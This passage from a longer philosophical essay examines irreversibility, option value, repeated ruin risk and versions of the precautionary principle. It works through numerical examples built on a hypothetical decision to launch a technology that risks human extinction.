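In one sense every choice is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a couple who go on holiday to Greece one July and can never spend that July anywhere else.

People who warn of irreversible harm usually mean that nobody could restore what was there before. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since we can replant a felled forest with some effort but cannot revive the dead. In *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, Ruhl (2007) uses the term "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort of getting back on track may be beyond a society's means. He adds that the word "irreversible" is neutral, because an irreversible change can be good, bad or mixed. Ruhl drew on discussions with the philosopher Neil Manson. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson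 (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each merely describes a change or also partly evaluates it.

Other people call a loss irreversible when nothing could make up for it. If tigers died out, no sum of money would replace them, because we don't value tigers the way we value money. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable even when we can do something about it, if what we can do is not enough.

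Economists call a choice irreversible when it closes off later choices, as when a firm spends money it cannot recover. A choice can do this before it has any permanent physical effect. Sunstein describes an American case in which Judge Breyer argued that officials rarely abandon a project once it is nearly complete. A late environmental study may therefore not change their decision, even though they could still stop the work.

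Something can be irreversible in one of these senses but not another. A company that signs a thirty-year lease closes off choices, but money would fully compensate it. Extinction is irreversible in all three senses, so it is easy to start from one and draw a conclusion that only another supports.

### Whether irreversibility is bad in itself

Permanence seems to make a bad change worse and a good change better, without being bad in itself. We hope the eradication of smallpox is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but as Sunstein points out, nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special precautions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 called for precaution against "serious or irreversible damage", as if these were separate grounds. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik treats reversibility as one factor in how serious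 a threat is.

The same seems true of extinction. Suppose that humanity dies out, but machines it left behind re-create it from stored embryos a thousand years later. Most of us would find this much less bad than permanent extinction, even though everyone now alive dies in both cases. The difference is the value of what happens after those thousand years, which the launch case already includes once we add the later future, F. If we then subtract more because extinction is permanent, we count the same loss twice.

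Even if nothing could compensate for extinction, that wouldn't settle whether to launch either. Sunstein stresses that a unique good need not be infinitely valuable. People will pay to save a species, but not everything they have, and they take some but not all possible precautions for their children. If we thought that no benefit could justify any risk of extinction, we would have to reject the launch even at a risk of one in a trillion. Holding back can also cause losses that nothing makes up for, such as the deaths of patients the technology would have cured.

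The closing off of later choices is different, because it can favour waiting even when the scores already include everything we might lose.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a natural area when it doesn't yet know what the area is worth. In Sunstein's account, their example is a virgin redwood forest that could be preserved or logged. Preserving the forest this year leaves the authorities free to log it next year, whereas logging it is irreversible. They should therefore count the loss of that choice against logging.

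*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) sets out a simple two-period version of the model. Suppose that logging now brings a sure gain of 10. Its later effects will be worth either 50, with probability 0.6, or −40, with probability 0.4, and the authorities will know which by the second period. If they log now, they can expect 10 + 30 − 16 = 24. If they wait, they will log only if the effects will be worth 50, and can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30, so they should wait.

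An analyst who forgot that news was coming would replace the uncertain later effects with their average, 14, and wrongly conclude that waiting is worth only 14. The difference between 30 and 14 is what economists call the quasi-option value of preserving the forest. It is never negative in this model, but it isn't always large enough to justify waiting. If logging now brought 20 instead of 10, it would be worth 34, and the authorities should log at once. Fisher and Hanemann accuse an earlier critic of confusing these two points, and they quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

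We can extend the launch case in the same way. Suppose the society can hold, run a test and then decide. If the test always reveals whether the technology is safe, the society launches in the safe case and gets 100, and holds back in the unsafe case and gets 85. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 85 = 98.5, less the cost of the delay. Launching now is worth 90, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than 8.5. Less reliable tests justify less delay:

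| Test | Expected value before the cost of delay | Largest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98.5 | 8.5 |
| Catches every unsafe case, but also flags a fifth of safe ones | 95.8 | 5.8 |
| Catches half of unsafe cases, with no false alarms | 94.25 | 4.25 |
| Teaches nothing | 90 | 0 |

The argument also depends on how hard it would be to undo a disaster. If the society could cancel a failed launch without loss and return to the held-back future, launching now would also be worth 98.5. The launch would serve as the test, so there would be no reason to wait. If cancelling it lost some amount of value k, launching now would be worth 98.5 − 0.1k, and waiting for a perfect test would be better only if k were more than ten times the value lost through the delay. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees here as well, and for extinction k is 85, because the whole value of the held-back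 future is gone.

All of these calculations use expected value, so the agent who waits can be risk-neutral. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made this point about a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. (Environmental economists had an older concept of option value that does depend on risk aversion, which is one reason for the name "quasi-option value".) In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects chose more flexible positions when they expected more information, as Henry's theory predicts, though their choices concerned investments rather than survival.

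Moral risk aversion can even weaken the case for a test. Without a test, an agent who squares probabilities would hold back for good, which she values at 85. She values testing first at 85 + 0.81 × 15 = 97.15, so she would accept a loss of up to 12.15 from the delay in return for the chance to launch safely. But an agent who follows maximin would accept no loss. The worst result of testing is the value of holding back minus the loss from the delay, and she can avoid that loss by giving up on the launch altogether.

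### What waiting has to achieve

Fisher later stated general conditions for option value, which Sunstein quotes. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one option must be irreversible. Each condition can fail in the launch case, and two further complications matter in practice.

Sometimes we can learn only by acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, we may not know whether there is oil off the California coast until someone drills an exploratory well. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think uncertainty about environmental costs is more often of the second kind, but they accept that the case for at least some development is stronger when only development will produce the information.

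If nobody can learn whether the technology is safe without launching it, waiting has no value in the launch case. A small trial may be a compromise. Suppose a trial always reveals whether the technology is safe, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if the technology is unsafe. Running the trial first is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 85 = 97.65, which justifies a delay that loses up to 7.65 in value. This is only a little less than a perfect test justifies, so a society can learn by acting if it can act on a scale unlikely to be fatal.

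Waiting can also be irreversible, because the opportunity to launch may disappear and leave the society with 85 for good. If the test is perfect and uses no resources, waiting is still better than launching now unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 63 per cent. The case for waiting is weaker if the delay exposes people to some other danger. Launching now is then better if the chance of extinction during the delay is above 8.6 per cent.

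A test is also worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the later future is worth 1,400, so that a risk-neutral society will launch only if the risk of extinction is below 1 per cent. If a test that catches half of unsafe cases raises no alarm, the risk falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. The society would still not launch, so the test isn't worth any delay. It would have to catch about 91 per cent of unsafe cases to be worth waiting for. Large stakes make it much more important not to launch too early, as Bostrom's calculation about delay showed, but they also mean that stronger evidence is needed to justify launching.

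Finally, a test helps only if the society acts on the result. If there is an even chance that the society will launch despite an alarm, a perfect test is worth only 4.25, the same as a test that misses half of the unsafe cases. Breyer's remark about nearly finished projects suggests that this risk grows as preparations continue during the test.

### When expected learning favours less caution

Sunstein thinks people who appeal to irreversibility often overlook that there may be irreversible losses both from cutting emissions and from failing to cut them. Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions give us the option of stopping global warming later at lower cost, since the gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. But money spent on building a power station to reduce emissions can't be recovered either. The OECD makes the same point about equipment with only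 one use, for which economists often give the example of a fishing fleet. Fisher concluded that we can't decide from irreversibility alone whether to invest in climate policy sooner or later. Sunstein accepts this, but thinks the likely damage justifies larger cuts.

The prospect of learning more can justify taking fewer precautions now. Suppose a town can build a high sea wall for 4 or a low one for 1. There is a 30 per cent chance that the sea will rise, in which case a low wall would lead to a flood costing 20. If the town can learn nothing more, it should build the high wall, because the low one has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. But suppose a study will settle the question before the sea rises, and the low wall can be raised later for 4. The town should then build the low wall and wait, which keeps its options open at an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. This works only because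 the town will learn in time, and we usually can't assume that about extinction.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices, or for cases in which each extra unit of development brings the same benefit. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews what happens when people can choose any amount of an activity and its benefits are not proportional to the amount. In 1980, Larry Epstein found a condition that determines whether someone who expects better information should do less now. It depends on how the benefit of doing slightly more now changes with what she might later believe. If that relationship is concave, she should do no more than she would if she didn't expect the information, and if it is convex, no less.

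Epstein's example is a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after it learns the price. If workers can easily replace machinery, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery. If they can't, it buys more, even though it can't resell it. Narain and colleagues deny that this is a real exception. They say the prospect of learning should move us towards whichever first choice leaves the most flexibility, which need not be the smallest one.

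Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that the answer can also depend on how quickly value diminishes. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, though in a model of consumption it describes diminishing value, not moral risk aversion. The coefficient is 0.5 if value is the square root of consumption, and 2 if value is minus one divided by consumption. In their model, the prospect of learning leads people to do less of a potentially harmful activity now if the coefficient is below 1, but more if it is above 1. Roughly, someone who expects to know more later can protect herself better then, so she has less reason to make sacrifices today.

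Narain and colleagues reply that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary for each result, so the case for flexibility can survive when the conditions fail. They accept two real exceptions but think them unusual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes a failure that arises when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

These disputes matter most for choices about degree, such as how much carbon to emit this decade. They don't affect the basic launch case, where the society either launches or doesn't. In that case, the prospect of learning more can raise the value of waiting but not the value of launching now, because nobody could use the information after a launch.

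### Repeated risk and ruin

A society may face the same choice many times. If it runs a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each period, its chance of surviving 100 periods is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long, it must keep the risk to about 0.1 per cent per period.

The writer Nassim Taleb and several co-authors, including the philosopher Rupert Read, argue that we can use ordinary risk management when the possible harm is local, but that the precautionary principle should settle the matter when the harm could be systemic and ruinous, such as the extinction of a species. In their summary of the argument in *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham write that ruin is "a statistical certainty" if people keep taking the risk, just as someone who jumps from a two-storey building may survive once but won't if he keeps doing it.

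The reply is that expected value already counts this. Suppose that 100 periods remain, each worth 1, and that a new practice would make every period 10 per cent better at a 1 per cent risk of extinction each time. The expected total is then about 69, compared with 100 without the practice. A risk-neutral society would refuse the practice unless it made each period at least about 59 per cent better. It would refuse even a single use, because an extra 0.1 in one period doesn't make up for a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100. The practice looks attractive only to someone who compares this period's gain with this period's risk and ignores the later periods. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, similarly thinks that expected value alone justifies a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies.

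The appeal to certainty also proves too much. Any constant risk leads to ruin eventually, but a society facing a risk of one in a million per year can expect to last about a million years. Every option carries some risk, since asteroids may hit a society that never launches anything. Ruin is also not certain if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each period, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent. The size of the risk therefore matters, as does whether people can reduce it over time, and expected value takes account of both.

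A rule against ruin would still change what a risk-neutral agent does in the repeated double-or-nothing game, which she would otherwise never stop playing. But the near-certainty of ruin can't justify the rule there, because she has already taken it into account, so someone who thinks she should stop needs a further reason.

### Caution in choices spread over time

Many real dangers build up through small steps. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that this is a problem for precautionary principles that require action only once a possible harm is likely and severe enough. Part of the appeal of these principles is that they seem to stop us from putting off necessary action. But each step may fall below the threshold, so a principle applied to one step at a time may never require action. Thoma concludes that precautionary principles must apply to whole series of choices, which requires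 more structure than their usual formulations have.

Suppose a laboratory runs a dangerous experiment repeatedly, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time, and its rule forbids a risk above 5 per cent. If the rule applies to each run separately, the laboratory can continue for ever, though the risk over 1,000 runs is about 63 per cent. If the rule applies to the whole series, the laboratory must stop after 51 runs.

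Thoma thinks that principles of this second kind invite procrastination too. By the fifty-second run, the first 51 risks are in the past and nothing has gone wrong. A director who ignores them will see only another 0.1 per cent risk, just as she did on the first day, and will carry on. The threshold is probably vague as well. If nobody can say exactly how much risk is too much, one more run never seems to make the difference, and she can always plan to stop tomorrow.

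According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, defenders of the principle who want to allow some trade-offs seem to need either a threshold or a clause that lets them ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. Such a clause is dangerous over time, because 100 increases of 0.1 per cent together produce a risk of about 9.5 per cent.

A risk-neutral director doesn't have this difficulty. Before each run, she asks whether its benefit justifies a 0.1 per cent risk to everything that remains. If it doesn't, she never starts. If it does, and nothing else changes, the fifty-second run is as reasonable as the first, and she can ignore the earlier runs without loss. Thoma's argument therefore counts more against thresholds than against caution itself. Still, real directors may misjudge the benefit or give in to pressure, and a firm limit set in advance could guard against both.

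In *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Martimort and Guillouet study such a limit, defining precaution as a cap on an activity and asking when it is worth having if nobody can adjust the cap for a fixed period. Sunstein calls the general idea "precommitment value" and compares it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Precommitment conflicts with option value because a society that binds itself gives up the freedom to respond to what it learns. A cap makes most sense when people are more likely to misuse that freedom than to learn something that would justify using it.

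### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The argument for waiting assumes that we can tell which option keeps more choices open. Some philosophers doubt that we can do this for the distant future, because we are unaware of many of the possibilities that matter most. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit people centuries later might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and could hardly have considered the benefits of modern science. We may be in a similar position.

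We might deal with this by adding one more possibility, "something we haven't thought of", and giving it a probability and a value, but it is hard to see what value to choose. The history of new technologies may suggest that unforeseen harms are usually larger than unforeseen benefits, which supports holding back. But we may also find it easier to think of reasons against acting than reasons for it, which supports launching. We have no reason to think these considerations balance exactly, so we can't assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. In the launch case, the advantage of a perfect test is at most 8.5, and the unknown effects of the delay could easily be larger.

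The objection raises two doubts. First, a measure that aims to keep options open may not do so. A long ban on a technology might drive research into secrecy, or leave a society without the means to survive some other disaster. Second, later people may not use their options well. Survival keeps open the choice to create a miserable future as well as a wonderful one, and Pettigrew's argument showed how much can depend on the miserable one.

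Defenders of waiting can reply that the objection doesn't favour launching either, since launching has unknown effects too. They can also say that some claims about options are much better supported than others. If a laboratory delays an experiment for two years to check its filters, we have good reason to think that it will learn something useful and can still run the experiment afterwards. The claim that humanity's survival will lead to better choices over millions of years is far more speculative. Anyone who relies on option value at that scale needs a reason to trust the people who will hold the options, and testing the technology can't provide one.

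## Unknown probabilities and the precautionary principle

In the launch case, everyone knows that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. In real decisions about new technologies, the chance is rarely known, and many people would give that as their reason for caution. They think we shouldn't risk a disaster if nobody can say how likely it is.

We know the probabilities of some extinction risks much better than others. Stefánsson notes that we can calculate the chance of an asteroid collision with good confidence, but he regards the estimates for AI as guesses. Climate change falls between the two. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences at 10 per cent or more, without giving an exact figure. Someone who is cautious because the probabilities are unknown should therefore worry more about AI than about asteroids, even if her best guess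 at the probability were the same for both.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this worry into a rule. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection when serious or irreversible damage threatens. This excludes one argument for doing nothing and leaves decision-makers to weigh everything else.

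In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version of the principle, the Wingspread statement. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents and requires an open, democratic decision that considers every alternative, including no action.

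The weak form doesn't settle the choice between Launch and Hold. It only rules out arguing for Launch on the ground that nobody has proved the technology dangerous. Sunstein thinks this is trivial, because everyone already accepts it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators have often treated missing proof as a reason to delay action, and Steel thinks the weak form also rules out relying on cost-benefit analysis when there are no probabilities to put into it. The history supports Steel, but a risk-neutral agent would not have made the regulators' mistake. She chooses Hold once the chance of extinction exceeds 15 per cent, even without proof that the disaster would happen.

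Putting the burden of proof on the technology's developers makes more difference. Defenders of this rule ask for evidence that meets some standard, not proof of absolute safety. A risk-neutral society could ask developers to show that the chance of extinction is below 15 per cent, or below 1 per cent if the later future is worth 1,400. Without evidence either way, it would hold back. The rule also encourages research, since developers would have a reason not to look for harm if they could proceed until someone proved it.

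A still stronger form would require regulation whenever there might be a risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. They would forbid the launch because it might cause extinction, but also forbid holding back because that might leave us without a defence against some future pandemic. Martin Peterson once formulated a precautionary rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a fixed level of value. If every option carries some chance of extinction, this rule removes them all.

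Defenders reply that most versions of the principle concern only serious threats, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. Steel examined alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken minor, easily reversed steps, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. This reply works well for food additives but less well for extinction, because limiting the principle to the gravest threats doesn't help when regulating and not regulating both carry a grave threat. We then have to compare how likely the threats are, which we supposedly can't do.

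### Choosing the best worst case

Maximin does not use probabilities. The worst result of Launch is 0 and the worst result of Hold is 85, so maximin favours Hold. But it would also favour Hold if Hold were worth only 1, and few people would give up a possible future worth 100 for that without asking how likely the disaster was.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to special circumstances. He adapts conditions that John Rawls had used to argue about justice, where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Maximin applies when:

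- we have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities;
- we care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes we are considering are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that this version fits everyday precautions such as buying insurance, as well as standard cases such as climate change.

It is reasonable to assume that we don't know the probabilities for AI, but not for asteroids. Even where we don't know a probability, we may know enough to decide. If experts could say only that the launch had less than a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, its expected value would be above 95, but maximin would ignore that upper limit.

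It is harder to say what makes an outcome realistic without mentioning its probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a coherent explanation of how it would happen, even if we think it will almost certainly never happen. This excludes disasters that someone has made up. But once a threat counts as realistic, maximin gives it the same influence whether it is nearly impossible or quite likely.

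Extinction is surely unacceptable, but the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. The launch case meets this condition only because Hold gives 85 for certain. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter 2024) criticises Henry Shue's use of Rawls's conditions to defend rapid cuts in emissions. Shue assumes that the cuts can have acceptable consequences, while delay might end civilisation. Steigleder and colleagues reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build it in time, and that the measures themselves may carry catastrophic risks. *Moral Uncertainty and Climate Change* gives the examples of civil nuclear power, which could help nuclear weapons to spread, and of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which could lead to political conflict, or to a catastrophic shock if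 the cooling suddenly stopped. If every option has an unacceptable worst case, maximin cannot guarantee an acceptable minimum.

The condition about gains provides most of the support for caution, and it concerns value rather than risk. In the launch case, success is worth 15 units more than holding back. Someone who cares little about that gain disagrees with those scores. Suppose she values success at only 86, against 85 for Hold. A risk-neutral agent with her values would choose Hold whenever the chance of extinction was above about 1.2 per cent. If she valued success at 85.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.12 per cent. She needs only a rough idea of the probability and no special attitude to risk. This is another case of diminishing value, in which the curve is almost flat above the level Hold guarantees.

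Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. He thinks some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. But this is also a claim about value. It would make the launch wrong even if we knew the chance of extinction was one in a trillion, so our ignorance of the probability would be irrelevant.

Greg Bognar argues that we don't need Gardiner's principle, because a risk-neutral agent who treats unknown possibilities as equally likely will make the same choices wherever the principle applies. In the launch case, she would value Launch at 50 and choose Hold. Critics object that she is pretending to know something she doesn't. Her answer also depends on how she lists the possibilities. If she distinguishes six ways for the launch to succeed from one way for it to kill everyone, extinction gets a probability of one in seven, Launch is worth about 85.7, and she launches. Assigning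 equal probabilities is therefore a poor general rule. But Bognar seems right that Gardiner's principle adds little, since someone who cares very little about the gains will choose Hold on almost any estimate.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that Gardiner's principle doesn't fit our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

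### Ambiguity aversion

We usually know something about a probability without knowing exactly what it is. Suppose the society's experts agree only that the chance of extinction from the launch lies between 5 and 20 per cent. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that in such cases we calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and rank the options by their lowest expected value.

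Launch is worth 95 if the chance of extinction is 5 per cent and 80 if it is 20 per cent, so its lowest expected value is 80. Hold is worth 85 whatever the probability, so an agent who compares the options by their lowest expected values chooses Hold. She may still be risk-neutral about known probabilities, and she would launch if she learned that the chance was exactly 10 per cent. She judges Launch by the least favourable estimate because she doesn't know which estimate is right.

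| Chance of extinction if the society launches | Lowest expected value of Launch | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 90 | Launch |
| Between 5% and 14% | 86 | Launch |
| Between 5% and 20% | 80 | Hold |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0 | Hold |

The rule gives the same result as expected value when the range is a single probability, and as maximin when the range includes every probability. Stefánsson thinks the rule is arguably too cautious, and mentions an alternative that takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values. With the range of 5 to 20 per cent, the agent would then choose Hold only if she gave the lowest value more than two-thirds of the weight.

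One objection is that the choice of range is arbitrary. In the launch case, the society holds back if the top of the range is above 15 per cent and launches otherwise. Suppose that a hundred experts put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and one puts it at 16 per cent. If the range includes every estimate, the society holds back because of that one expert. If it averaged the estimates instead, it would get about 1.15 per cent and launch. The society could leave out the highest estimate, but the rule gives no way to decide which estimates to leave out.

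The rule can also make people refuse free information. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of extinction is exactly 10 per cent, so the agent plans to launch. A laboratory then offers her a report that is equally likely to be red or green. She knows that the colour may be related to the danger, but not how. After a red report, the chance of extinction could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and after a green report it would be 20 per cent minus that figure. Whichever colour she sees, the lowest expected value of Launch falls to 80, and she holds back. Before seeing the report, she knows it would make her hold back, which she values at 85, while she values launching at 90. She would therefore give up as much as 5 units of value to avoid seeing it. A risk-neutral agent with a single estimate never has a reason to do this, because she can always ignore the report.

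A defender can reply that the agent should decide in advance to launch, whatever the report shows, and then keep to her plan. But she would then have to launch when her own rule favoured Hold, and it is unclear why she should trust the rule before she sees the report and ignore it afterwards.

The rule also recommends caution about extinction only if we know more about the safe option than about the dangerous one. Suppose that holding back would leave the society exposed to another danger, whose chance of causing extinction is between 0 and 10 per cent. Hold's lowest expected value is then 76.5, and an ambiguity-averse society launches. When the effects of both options are poorly understood, ambiguity aversion may favour either one.

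Someone who was only ambiguity-averse would launch if the chance of extinction were known to be 14 per cent. Many people would find that known chance no more acceptable than an unknown one, which suggests that ambiguity isn't their main concern. Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does.

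### Can the principle allow trade-offs?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He supports this with two theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other plausible requirements on choice.

His first theorem concerns a version of the principle that compares options only by their chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose two research programmes each have a 10 per cent chance of a fatal outcome. The first has a 9 per cent chance of causing a terrible war and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the second has a 1 per cent chance of causing the war and a 9 per cent chance of causing extinction. On this principle, the programmes are equally good because a fatal outcome is equally likely. But surely we should prefer the one less likely to cause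 extinction. A defender can avoid this result by saying that the principle applies only when the chances of a fatal outcome differ.

The second theorem uses a weaker principle. If two possible catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely, we should reject an option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe. Peterson shows that this conflicts with a requirement to allow some trade-offs, together with some standard conditions on preference. To see the conflict, suppose a society can choose between two plans:

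| Plan | Excellent future (100) | Bleak future (10) | Extinction (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 85% | 5% | 10% | 85.5 |
| Timid | 5% | 90% | 5% | 14 |

If an extra 5 percentage points is a sufficient difference, the principle forbids the bold plan, however much better the plan is in other ways. Anyone who thinks the bold plan is acceptable must either reject the principle or require a larger difference.

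Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's trade-off condition assumes we can compare fatal outcomes with non-fatal ones, which supporters of precaution may deny. Steel objected that the condition requires some increase in the chance of catastrophe to exactly balance a given benefit, and he thought any choice of size for this increase would be arbitrary. Peterson responded that he could extend his results, but Boyer-Kassem was not persuaded.

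The extension in Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) doesn't assume that we can compare all outcomes or all probabilities, or that any risk exactly balances any benefit. The second theorem requires only one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which one option is sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe but still acceptable. The proof is very short because the principle rules out any such option.

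Stewart's result overcomes the objections to Peterson's technical assumptions, but it also shows how little the theorem proves. A supporter of the principle can consistently deny that there is any such pair of options. She must then choose the timid plan even if the bold plan's excellent future were a million times better, which makes her position extreme but not incoherent. Stefánsson's impossibility results, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also illustrate how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

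One way to keep some trade-offs is to apply precaution only after comparing expected values. In Stewart's two-step rule, we first discard any option that doesn't have the highest expected value on at least one probability in the range, and then choose the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the chance of extinction from the launch lies between 5 and 20 per cent, both options survive the first step, since Launch is better below 15 per cent and Hold is better above it. The second step selects Hold. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so we first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value among the remaining options. Their approach gives much more weight to precaution and is less attractive when the difference in risk is tiny.

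Steel tries to make the principle workable by fitting its parts together. We choose a safety target, such as avoiding extinction, and then look for the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. If a bare possibility of extinction were enough to require precautions, we would have to guard against both launching and holding back. So we might require experimental evidence for a mechanism that could cause extinction. If only the danger from the launch meets this standard, we should take precautions against the launch. Steel adds that we should choose the least burdensome precaution that the principle consistently recommends, which might be a test rather than a permanent ban.

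This avoids paralysis without requiring exact probabilities. But the standard of evidence may lead us to neglect whichever danger scientists have studied less. If they have examined the launch for years and hardly studied the dangers of holding back, only the launch will have a well-supported mechanism for disaster, even if holding back is more dangerous.

### Catastrophes in the tail

Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can justify great caution on expected value grounds alone. His "dismal theorem" concerns climate change. In his view, we have so little experience of extreme warming that we should use a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. If the harm grows fast enough as the probability falls, the worst outcomes dominate the calculation, and the expected loss can be infinite.

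Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that warming will cut the world's consumption to a half of its present level, a 0.5 per cent chance that it will cut it to a quarter, a 0.25 per cent chance of an eighth, and so on. These chances add up to 2 per cent. Let present consumption be 1, and let the value of consumption c be −1/c. The first three outcomes then lose 1, 3 and 7 units of value. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.01, 0.015 and 0.0175. Each later outcome adds nearly 0.02, so the total grows without limit. An agent who maximises expected value would accept any guaranteed level of consumption above zero to avoid this gamble.

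The result depends heavily on how we measure value. If value is the square root of consumption, the same probabilities give an expected loss of about 0.9 per cent, and the agent would give up only about 1.8 per cent of her consumption to avoid the gamble. Both formulas belong to the family that Weitzman used, which has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion. In this example the expected loss is infinite if the coefficient is 2 or more and finite if it is lower. Economists can try to estimate the coefficient from ordinary choices, but we can learn very little from those choices about how much worse it is to have a two-thousandth of present consumption than a thousandth, and nobody could survive on either.

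Extinction also doesn't fit the formula well. Being dead is different from having almost no consumption, so a formula for the value of consumption doesn't measure how bad people's deaths would be. John Broome doubts that catastrophes can be bad without limit, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. If he is right, the expected loss is finite, though it may still be very large.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad would also make it impossible to choose between precautions. *Moral Uncertainty and Climate Change* points out that reducing the risk by 1 per cent and reducing it by 50 per cent would both have infinite expected value, so we would have to be indifferent between them. The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck raised the more practical problem that, even if preventing catastrophe deserves priority, the money for climate policy might do more good if we spent it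 on other catastrophic risks.

Weitzman had another argument, which doesn't need infinite losses. He said that if a policy-maker thinks he and his opponents are equally likely to be right about fat tails, policy should lean towards his view, because wrongly ignoring fat tails has much worse consequences. *Moral Uncertainty and Climate Change* extends this argument to doubts about ethics. In the launch case, someone might be evenly split between a view on which the later future is worth 1,400 and a view on which it counts for nothing. If she can compare the two views on one scale, which many philosophers doubt, she can use the average of 700. She will then choose Hold whenever the chance of extinction is above about 1.9 per cent. This is a good expected-value argument for caution. But if one of the views treated extinction as infinitely bad, that view would settle every decision, however little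 she believed it.

### Speculative dangers without a limit

If a large enough catastrophe can outweigh almost any doubt about whether it will happen, it is hard to say when precaution should stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that each speculative danger to humanity seems to justify more research into how likely it is and how to prevent it, because the possible loss seems more important than any other use of our money, however much we have already spent. He compares these dangers to black holes that could absorb all our resources.

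Choosing the cheapest precautions, as Steel recommends, makes any given level of safety cheaper but doesn't tell us what level to aim for. Munthe also asks people who worry about very speculative catastrophes why they don't go to mass to avoid the possibility of hell. Olle Häggström replies that different religions give conflicting instructions, and that we have much better evidence for the catastrophes. Munthe answers that there are also countless conflicting ways to protect humanity. He adds that any minimum level of evidence would be arbitrary, and would conflict with the idea that a very uncertain danger can be serious enough to deserve attention.

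The problem is less severe when there is a safe option. In the launch case, suppose the later future is worth F, and F is large enough that a risk-neutral society will choose Hold. A perfect test would have a 90 per cent chance of showing that the technology is safe, in which case the society would launch and gain 15 units. The test is therefore worth 13.5 units, however large F is. The society has no reason to spend everything on studying the danger, because it can avoid the danger by not launching.

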